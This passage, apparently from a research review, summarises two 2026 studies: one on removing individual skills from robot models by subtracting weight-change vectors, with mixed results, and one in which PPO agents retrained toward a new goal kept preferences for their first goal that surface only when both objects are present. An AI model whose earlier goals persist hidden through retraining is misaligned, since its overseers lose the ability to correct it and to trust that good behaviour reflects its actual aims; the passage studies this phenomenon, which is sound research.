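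Removing a skill is another way to test whether a network stores its abilities separately. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) subtracted a vector of weight changes associated with one skill from large robot models and checked whether the other skills still worked. In one set of tasks, the edit suppressed five of ten skills while leaving the comparison skills working. The edit failed to suppress three others, and in the remaining two cases the model's overall performance collapsed. In three other sets of tasks, the skills did not separate cleanly or the comparison skills collapsed. Some skills are therefore more separable than others within a single model, and success with one edit does not reliably predict success with another.

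Ordinary retraining can also leave an old goal in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents to reach an object of one color and shape, then retrained most of them to reach a different object. Retraining changed both the reward rule and the goal's appearance, but not how movement worked. When later offered pairs of objects, the retrained agents still valued features of their first goal, including some that the second goal didn't share.

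The retraining mazes without distractors did not contain the old object, so nothing discouraged the agent from preferring it. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent also learned less about the new goal. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring can find the ring by its color and has little reason to learn its shape. An agent can therefore earn the new reward reliably and still keep its old preference, which shows only when both objects are present.
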